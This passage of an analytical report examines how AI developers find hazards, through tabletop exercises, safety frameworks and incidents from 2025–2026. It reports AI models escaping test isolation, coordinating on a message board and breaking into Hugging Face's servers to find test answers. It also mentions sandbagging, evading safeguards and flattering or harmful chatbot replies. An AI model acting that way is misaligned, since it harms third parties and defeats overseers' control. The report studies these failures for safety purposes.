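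### Intelligence Rising

The AI exercise closest to a wargame is "Intelligence Rising", which Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues developed to explore how competition over AI might unfold. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game, in which four teams play governments, such as China's and the United States', and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. The designers find in-person games more instructive than online ones.

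*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 recurring patterns from 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

They also present these patterns alongside the game mechanics behind them, which helps readers judge which patterns came from the players. If the rules reward the first team to build a powerful AI, teams will race in most games, so seeing a race in forty-three games is hardly better evidence that real companies would race than seeing it in one. The ways players tried to get out of the race are more informative, unless the rules supplied those options too.

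The evidence has other weaknesses. The designers facilitated the games, so they were judging something they had built and run, and they had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They later compared their observations with real events, but only informally, which makes it easy to remember the matches and forget the rest. None of the broad findings was a new hazard, because researchers had worried about AI races before anyone played the game.

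### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has published results from several exercises in which players had to respond to an AI crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the crisis was a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), it was a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, part of a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila.

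| Exercise | Groups and players | Hazard the designers wrote in | What the players concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two Moonshots** (Predd and colleagues) | 6 groups | China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, then an American company says it has crossed the threshold | Government must be able to check such claims quickly |
| **Robot Insurgency** (Smith and colleagues) | 4 groups, 50 players | Rogue AI agents attack vehicles, robots, water and power | Government must find out quickly who is responsible |
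| **Viral Uplift** (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 groups, 119 players | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and others race to acquire similar weapons | Better biological surveillance comes first |
| **European exercises** (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 groups of 15 to 20 officials | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then a rival appears that anyone can download | Governments need an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis |

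Each scenario began with the main danger already specified, so the players could not discover it. Some of the conclusions also follow closely from the script. In Robot Insurgency, the first briefing described a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles but did not identify the attacker. The players had to respond without this information, and they concluded that they needed to know who was responsible.

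The players added more when they worked out the consequences of misjudging whether China or an AI was responsible. The designers had supplied the uncertainty and the military options, but the players explained why the options conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a clash around Taiwan. If an AI was acting on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so if they guessed wrong in the first days, they might lose the partner they needed most.

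Two of the four groups discussed how the public would respond and raised the possibility that frightened citizens might act on their own against the machines. The published summary of the scenario does not mention this possibility, so it is the best candidate for a hazard that the players contributed. However, Smith and colleagues do not report whether the designers had already thought of it. They were looking for gaps in the government's plans and abilities, so their notes were not designed to separate hazards the players introduced from those the designers had anticipated.

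In the European exercises, officials had no threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company. The designers wrote that conflict of interest into the scenario, but the delay came from the officials' own behaviour. A developer could use the same exercise to test whether its managers recognise a signpost when it appears.

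### The AI 2027 game and exercises behind closed doors

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have predicted events somewhat too early, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to prepare its scenario, *AI 2027*. It wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It now offers to run its exercise for other groups, according to its *About Us* page.

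In some versions of the game, the person playing the AIs draws their goals at random from a range that includes aligned and misaligned ones. The designers therefore built in the possibility of misalignment, but the other players' failure to notice it could be a real finding. There appears to be no public record of what happened in the 25 exercises or which parts of the scenario came from them. The scenario also influences the games, because players who start from the published version inherit its assumptions about the speed of progress. A game that ends in superintelligence is thus not independent support for the forecast.

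Governments have run their own exercises, mostly about cyberattacks:

- In June 2024 more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on the first US federal exercise about AI attacks. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) notes that the organisers kept the incident secret, as they usually do.
- In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise on possible AI futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary.
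- In April 2026 the US Army asked executives from more than a dozen companies where it should invest in automated cyber defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).
- In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports.

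In each of the three cyber exercises, the organisers chose the type of attack in advance. Any new hazards the participants found have not been made public, and where the scenario is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether participants discovered a hazard or the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies also privately work through the political reaction to a large AI incident. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow.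 The incidents she describes begin with a malicious user or with agents that escape a company's control, so they do not include a payments jam caused by agents doing exactly what their owners asked.

### Repeated runs and artificial players

If an exercise measures something, a second group should reach similar results. All four Robot Insurgency groups asked who was behind the attack, whether more attacks would follow and whether anyone could shut down the affected machines. But they had all heard nearly the same briefing, which raised some of those questions. The sessions also differed, because the designers adjusted the scenario as they went along and the mix of players varied. The first group's 14 players included two current or former government officials, while all 11 players in the fourth were officials. No published study appears to have repeated one of these AI exercises unchanged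 with enough groups to measure how closely the results agree.

Agreement matters less when the aim is to find new hazards, since one group's good idea is valuable even if no other group has it. The organisers then need enough runs to catch it. If a hazard comes up in a proportion q of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it comes up at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a hazard arises in a quarter of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 25 percent with one run, 68 percent with four and 94 percent with ten. A company that does a single run and hears nothing new has therefore learned little about what it is missing. More runs will also produce more false alarms.

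Language models could play thousands of games cheaply in place of human players, if they played as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares simulated players with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The simulated players and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The results varied with the model and its instructions. Having a model write out a discussion among the players, rather than asking it directly for a team's decision, changed how aggressive the simulated team was and how many actions it took.

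The simulated discussions also lacked real interaction between the players, a serious defect because that interaction is the main reason to hold an exercise. The models are more than two years old and newer ones may do better, but there is still no settled explanation of how AI players behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps has held a tournament of humans against AI. But a model might win such a tournament by doing things no human commander would do, which would make it a poor stand-in for one.

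The payments company has an advantage here because some of the actors it worries about are AI agents. People could play the bankers and officials while copies of the real agent handle simulated accounts. The copies' moves would then be direct evidence of how the agent behaves in that setting, without any need to assume that it resembles a person.

### Training, persuasion or discovery

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations, which it says are meant to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption by AI. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, also describes the published reports as a growing body of evidence about human reasoning. Exercises have long served both aims. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that when RAND used exercises to study attacks on information systems in the 1990s, one purpose was to help build a national consensus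 on strategy. RAND had previously used the same method to study nuclear proliferation.

The published AI exercises are better evidence that exercises help people prepare than that they reveal new hazards. They exposed missing plans, powers and information, but the designers supplied the largest hazards. The evidence on preparation is also incomplete, because none of these reports compares how players and non-players handled a later crisis. Millennium Challenge is much better evidence that an exercise can reveal something new. Unlike the AI exercises, it had a determined opponent who was free, at first, to do things the organisers had not planned.

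Exercises can also be useful for persuasion, since two hours spent handling the consequences of a danger may sway a doubtful decision-maker more than another memo would. But an exercise about an imaginary danger could be just as convincing, which is the overcorrection that Chang and colleagues warned about.

To tell discovery from persuasion, a developer would have to start keeping records before play. The designers would list every hazard in the scenario, rules and injects, and write down what they expect the players to raise. Before the briefing, each player would separately list the hazards they already knew of, with a probability for each. During play, a notetaker would record every hazard raised, what prompted it, and whether it was on one of these lists. Someone who had not designed the exercise would then check, by an agreed date, whether the hazards raised are real.

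In an invented log for the payments exercise, the entries might look like this:

| Hazard in the log | On an earlier list? | What prompted it | Result of the later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents all move savings in the same minute | Yes, the designers' | The starting scenario | No check needed to see that it was not new |
| No one at the central bank answers at night | Yes, one player's | A question from the treasurer | True, but the company could have learned it by asking its staff |
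| Owners overload the banking apps when agents go off | No | The emergency switch | A bank's load test confirms it |
| A rival's agents pay the same bills twice | No | The owners switch to a rival | A trial finds that the bank rejects the second payment |

Participants in the exercise raised four hazards. Two were new, and one of those, the overloaded apps, was real. To test whether playing the game helped, the company could give a second group the same briefing and two hours to list hazards without playing. If that group also lists the overloaded apps, the company can do without umpires and roles.

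The later check has a precedent in a US military project on information and influence. The Center for Advanced Red Teaming (2021) distilled 46 propositions from an earlier assessment and tabletop exercises into 12 that it could test, then ran six experiments with 223 people. The participants lived in the United States and stood in for foreign populations with similar cultural backgrounds, so the experiments had limits too. A developer can often test the real system rather than a stand-in.

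The log should also be hard to alter. An umpire may have good reasons to restart a game, as the controllers did in 2002, but the first result should stay in the log, along with the reason for the restart.

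## How developers' published frameworks choose hazards

Once someone finds a hazard, in an exercise or elsewhere, the developer has to decide whether to track it. Developers explain how they make that decision in their published safety frameworks. These documents are good evidence of what a developer has promised and how it justifies its list of hazards, but weak evidence of what its staff do day to day.

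Tracking a hazard has practical consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and kept many jobs paused until they could run on more secure systems. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had met the threshold. Without a threshold, managers would have had to justify each of these measures from scratch.

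### OpenAI's five criteria

The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI tracks a hazard if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** in at least one plausible scenario, thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
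- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's February 2025 version had four similar criteria but no separate one for measurability.

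The fixed date in the fourth criterion is a useful safeguard. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, every model might look slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would appear to pose a new danger.

OpenAI's watch list, which it calls Research Categories, covers five things an AI model might do: act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform on tests, survive and copy itself without help, undermine safeguards, and help make nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for each and to publish summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers periodic reviews of the evidence. The policy sets no deadline for deciding whether an entry should move up.

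OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties. The section on identifying risks says OpenAI uses "a variety of structured processes" but does not name them. The company draws on its own research and on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control.

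The new document sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A fresh search for hazards at that threshold would probably have found many more candidates than the old one allowed. But the list grew only a little, and its four categories are those named in the European code the document is meant to satisfy.

When OpenAI announced the new policy, it described the older one as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026 it promised to change the older policy too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a rewrite. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and it has not said whether the five criteria will change.

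### The promise to look for unknown risks

The first version of the policy, which OpenAI (2023) called a beta, was much more ambitious. The company wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team would run the search and report every month to the advisory group, the company's leaders and its board. To add a category, the team would submit the proposed wording with the evidence for and against.

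This resembled horizon scanning, with someone responsible for it and a way for its findings to lead to a decision. The team's head, Aleksander Madry, repeated the promise in a statement to the US Senate. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he explained that people can test the obvious dangers carefully and still miss an important one.

OpenAI opened part of its search for hazards to the public by running a contest for unusual but plausible ways to misuse its models, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, disrupting flights by radio and interfering with patients' medical doses. OpenAI says the contest helped it find new types of risk. None of these three ideas became its own tracked or watch-list category, although staff may have used them in their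 tests.

About 70 percent of entrants emphasised persuasion, a known risk that OpenAI had listed first among the team's subjects in the contest announcement. A later contest could avoid this priming by collecting entries before showing people the company's list.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the phrase "unknown unknowns", the dedicated search and the monthly report. It still promises to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and to review the whole policy at least once a year, but this is a weaker commitment than actively looking for new information. The list of changes at the end of the document includes a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking and testing the safeguards, but it omits the end of the dedicated search.

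OpenAI may have continued the search without describing it. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. The first is for helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second is for helping a well-funded team to develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems. The fourth covers AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could upset international security.

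Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and to state in it the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy contains no test like OpenAI's five criteria for admitting a hazard. Anthropic can therefore adjust its criteria quickly, and readers can check whether they have changed between reports. But a company that writes its criteria alongside the assessment can more easily fit them to the hazards it has already chosen.

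Anthropic has revised its policy often, and it publishes a reason for each revision. For example, a May 2026 version changed the threshold for new weapons to follow the underlying danger more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision is useful when knowledge changes quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to an earlier promise.

When Anthropic commissions an external review under the policy, it asks reviewers whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", how sound the reasoning is and where they disagree. It does not specifically ask which risks are missing, although adding that question would take almost no effort.

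### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names the same four risk categories as OpenAI's legal document and also asks developers to use a structured process to identify other systemic risks. METR (2025) published a model framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, in which developers identify risks before analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. A company that signs the Code and covers only the four named risks should therefore be able to show how it looked for others.

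California's SB 53 requires less of a search for hazards, because the law itself defines catastrophic risk and a developer can comply without looking for dangers outside that definition. According to Anthropic's summary of the law, developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic noted that developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may have to pay penalties if they break their published commitments. The penalties may also lead developers to promise "structured processes" rather than something easier to check, such as a monthly report.

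Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for its legal duties. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which have no thresholds of their own in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Readers therefore need to check both documents to see whether a company covers a hazard.

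The hazard lists in laws and company policies also influence each other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies now write documents to match the laws. Both could therefore omit the same hazard, so their agreement doesn't show that the lists are complete.

### Persuasion

Persuasion shows how a hazard can leave one list and return on another. In 2023 OpenAI tracked it at four levels:

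| Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| **Low** | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article |
| **Medium** | Match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
| **High** | Match a person who can change opinion across a whole country |
| **Critical** | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk was still above medium after safeguards. It warned that persuasion at the critical level could be used to control nations, extract secrets and interfere with democracy.

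In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked list without moving it to the watch list. It said that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions across society, such as standards for showing where a picture or video came from, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, including the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

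In 2023, the old category included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. The 2025 watch list still covers both, with deception under the category of undermining safeguards and social engineering under that of acting for long periods without direction.

The new policy divided experts. Fortune (2025) reports that some praised its clearer categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. On persuasion, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond too, but said OpenAI was still responsible for its part, and he pointed to the critical level in the company's earlier policy. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 to evaluate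 the argument, and it recommended putting persuasion back at least as a research category, but this is weak evidence because another prompt might have produced a different answer.

OpenAI's case is reasonable for ordinary political persuasion. A slightly more persuasive opinion piece does not kill thousands of people, and the damage from a swayed election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But that difficulty is partly a weakness of the definition, because a harm can be very serious without being easy to count. The argument also fails at the critical level, because a model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could probably obtain a weapon's components or the password to a power station.

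Omitting persuasion from the watch list is even harder to defend, because a hazard can go there without meeting the five criteria, as long as it could "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI explained why it stopped requiring tests of persuasion before each release, but not why it stopped listing persuasion as a subject to study. It did say it would continue to study persuasion outside the policy.

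Thirteen months later, OpenAI restored the hazard as "harmful manipulation" in the document it wrote for regulators. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic's list for SB 53 has no such category, so the European code is the more likely reason OpenAI restored it. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets no levels for it, but sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It still argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

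That argument is sound for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and leave a pattern that one conversation with a model would not reveal. Monitoring would be less help against a model at the old critical level, because the model might do the damage before anyone noticed a pattern. OpenAI could still test for that extreme case before release and rely on monitoring for ordinary campaigns. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, which shows that a developer can at least write one. The persuasion category came back in OpenAI's legal paperwork with less detail than it had in 2023.

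### Foresight techniques in the documents

Most of the techniques that intelligence agencies use do not appear by name in either company's policies. In the table, "similar" means that a company describes a practice with much the same purpose.

| Technique | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon scanning** | Similar: continuous search for unknown risks | Similar: literature reviews, market analyses and outside experts | Not mentioned |
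| **Premortem** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Key assumptions check** | Not mentioned | Similar: records conditions that could undermine a decision to accept a risk | Not mentioned |
| **Signposts** | Stated, as risk levels | Stated, as thresholds | Stated, as thresholds |
| **Contrarian review** | Similar: outside audits of test results | Similar: optional outside opinions | Similar: internal and external critics of risk reports |
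| **Devil's advocate** | Similar: evidence against each proposed change | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Competing hypotheses** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Tabletop exercise** | Similar: yearly safety drills | Drills given lower priority | Not mentioned |
| **Retrospective scoring** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Similar: publicly grades progress on safety goals |

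Signposts are the only technique that both companies state plainly, and they work only for hazards already on the list. Most of the reviews also begin after someone has chosen what to assess. The techniques best suited to finding new hazards, such as premortems and horizon scanning, are missing or appear only in a general form.

A company may use a technique that is marked "Not mentioned". Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has a formal part in reviewing the company's reports, yet the main text of the current policy does not name it. OpenAI has told a reporter that its teams discuss a range of crisis scenarios. Companies may leave such work out because it changes often, because describing it would reveal weaknesses, or because a regulator could enforce a published promise. It is just as easy to assume too much about a technique that is mentioned. OpenAI's 2023 search for unknown risks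 would score well in any such table, but there is little public evidence of what it involved apart from the contest.

### Testing the criteria as a filter

OpenAI requires a tracked hazard to meet all five criteria, which makes the filter strict. Suppose a real hazard has a 90 percent chance of passing each one, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

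so the company would leave 41 percent of real hazards off the list. If an imaginary hazard has a 50 percent chance of passing each criterion, only about 3 percent of those would get through. In signal detection terms, the company has chosen to accept more misses to avoid false alarms, which is understandable when each entry costs so much.

A hazard's results on the criteria are unlikely to be independent. A truly new hazard may fail the first two together, because nobody has yet traced a path from it to harm or built a test for it. The misses would then be concentrated among the hazards most likely to surprise the company.

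The payments case shows how the filter might work:

| Criterion | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Yes | The team has described how agents could all react to the same news |
| **Measurable** | Partly | A test on 10,000 copies shows whether agents act together, but not whether banks would cope |
| **Severe** | Not as described | The assumed loss of $400 million is hundreds of times too small |
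| **Net new** | Probably | Trading programs moved money in step before 2021, but not for millions of households |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Yes | People could not pay for things from the first minute |

On these figures OpenAI would reject the hazard, and the loss is also below the $1 billion in its legal document. But the severity criterion requires only one plausible scenario that is bad enough. If the team described a jam that spread to several countries and lasted two weeks, the hazard might pass. The decision would then depend heavily on who wrote the scenario and how severe they were willing to make it.

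Measurability is the most questionable of the five criteria because it concerns what the company knows, whereas the other four concern the danger itself. For example, OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in 2023 but moved them to the watch list in 2025, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. That reason would apply equally to a weapon that was easy to build. OpenAI's better reason was that a would-be bomb maker still needs nuclear material and special equipment.

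A new hazard can have the same problem. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, no developer had a test for whether training a model on flawed code would make it malicious in general, so the criterion would have kept that hazard off the tracked list until somebody found it.

The defence is that a company cannot respond to a threshold it has no way of detecting. If OpenAI tracked a hazard without a test, its staff would have to argue about every release, and calling the hazard "tracked" might give false comfort. The watch list holds such hazards until a test exists, though it cannot include a hazard that nobody has named. This is a good defence as long as people work on the tests. OpenAI has promised to do that work for everything on the list, but without a deadline an entry could stay there for years.

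Companies can also act with less measurement than the defence implies. OpenAI attaches safeguards to some hazards on its own watch list that it cannot yet measure rigorously. For example, if a model reaches a high level in any tracked category, the company requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish and depended on subjective assessments. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a better test.

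A developer could therefore require measurability only for setting a precise threshold, and take a hazard seriously before anyone can measure it. Each hazard on the watch list would have a named owner and a deadline for a usable test. If the deadline passed without one, the company would have to adopt a precaution that did not need a test, or publish its reasons for waiting longer.

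## AI incidents compared with the hazards developers were tracking

Incidents are an outside check on developers' hazard lists because they show which harms occurred and whether anyone had prepared for them. The six events compared here date from 2025 and 2026, and each involves a general-purpose model from a major developer. For each, the public record is sufficient to establish whether the developer was tracking the hazard, who had warned of it, how it was discovered and what changed afterward. The selection also had to include successes, in which a developer found a problem before it hurt anyone.

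The six incidents are not a random sample, so they can't show how often developers' hazard lists anticipate incidents. Outsiders know of three of them only because a developer chose to disclose them.

| Event | Status at the time | Earlier public warning | Who found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations with people in distress, 2025 | Left out of the safety framework | A lawsuit over another company's chatbot, 2024 | Families, journalists and OpenAI | New standard tests, parental controls, an updated model |
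| Sexualised images made with Grok, turn of 2026 | Left out of the safety framework | Press reports, 2025 | The people pictured and other users | Limits on image editing, official investigations |
| Intrusions run with Claude, 2025 | Watch list | Anthropic's report on a similar crime, August 2025 | Anthropic | Banned accounts, better detection |
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | Tracked | Experiments on cheating by models, 2025 | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Wider monitoring, clearer rules for stopping tests |
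| Astra's ability in cyberattacks, August 2026 | Tracked | OpenAI's own threshold | OpenAI | Paused work, stronger safeguards, limited access |
| Google's penalty on written reasoning, disclosed October 2026 | Tracked indirectly, under loss of control | Research from 2025 | Google | No known harm, and support for an existing rule |

### Harms below the severity bar

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Journalists and other families described users whose delusions had deepened during long conversations with chatbots.

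OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap between the groups.

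These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these users would have been unwell anyway, and the estimates include no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the numbers significantly.

OpenAI had deliberately left these harms out of its safety framework because its severity criterion limits the framework to far larger disasters. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its other safety work dealt with many lesser harms and that it was studying its models' effects on emotional well-being outside the framework.

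Setting the scope only determines which team is responsible for a hazard, and that team can still be unprepared. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests until October 2025.

| Share of difficult test conversations handled acceptably | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after the update |
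|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |

Before the update, the model did best on the hazard OpenAI had been testing for longest. This is consistent with regular testing being helpful, though the three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard. OpenAI graded these tests automatically. Independent clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A developer would find it hard to set a precise threshold based on such judgments, although OpenAI was able to use them to test and improve the model.

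A horizon scan could have picked up the danger of emotional reliance earlier. In October 2024, ten months before the Raine lawsuit, a mother sued another company, Character.AI, over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The case was widely reported. It is less clear whether a scan could have picked up the danger of delusion. The flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 was a sign that a model might validate false beliefs, but few people had yet described what that could do to someone losing touch with reality. A scan would also have found dozens of other complaints about chatbots, and nobody has checked how many of those pointed to real hazards.

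The images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were much easier to foresee. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. xAI restricted the feature in January after an outcry, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

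xAI's published risk framework dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so this harm was outside it. The company's rules for users nevertheless banned sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people. Journalists had also reported in 2025 that Grok's tools could produce such pictures. A red cell playing a harasser would have found the problem in minutes, but it would have told xAI little that was not already in the newspapers. The missing step was a response agreed in advance, such as switching off edits to photographs of real people as soon as a set number of abusive images appeared. This judgment does not depend on hindsight either, because people had been abusing other image tools in this way for years.

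### Claude as a burglar's tool

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

Anthropic's safety policy effectively put cyberattacks on a watch list, naming them as a danger that needed further investigation but setting no threshold for them. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. A team that had already written a list of signposts for automated attacks could have counted this case as one of them.

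Anthropic's monitoring caught the later campaign in September, and the company closed the accounts and warned the victims. This was a partial success, since Anthropic noticed before any victim had publicly identified the source, but some intruders had already got in. Outside security researchers complained that the disclosure contained too little technical detail to check. Readers also can't tell from it how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed. A threshold might have prompted stronger safeguards sooner, but Anthropic found the intruders without one, so the case is better evidence for monitoring how people use a model after release than for tracking a hazard.

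### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolated test systems to contain them. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

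OpenAI was tracking this hazard. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with high cyber ability that could also act on its own for long periods might bypass the isolation and monitoring the company relied on to control every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and the company did not treat a test as equally dangerous. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most internal coding agents, but not of the models in these tests.

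Staff also had several weeks of warning:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, the security team opened an incident and repaired the affected system. Its leaders did not know what the message board meant, and testing resumed.
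- **11 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it.
- **19 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day.

This was a warning–response gap, although the late-May observation was closer to a sign than a warning, because the leaders who later handled the incident had never learned of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. The company's technical report, as Axios quotes it, says only that they "could have". The stronger wording is easier to justify for late May, when agents had already broken an explicit restriction, than for the alert in June. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge whether the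 on-call staff's decision was unreasonable given what they knew.

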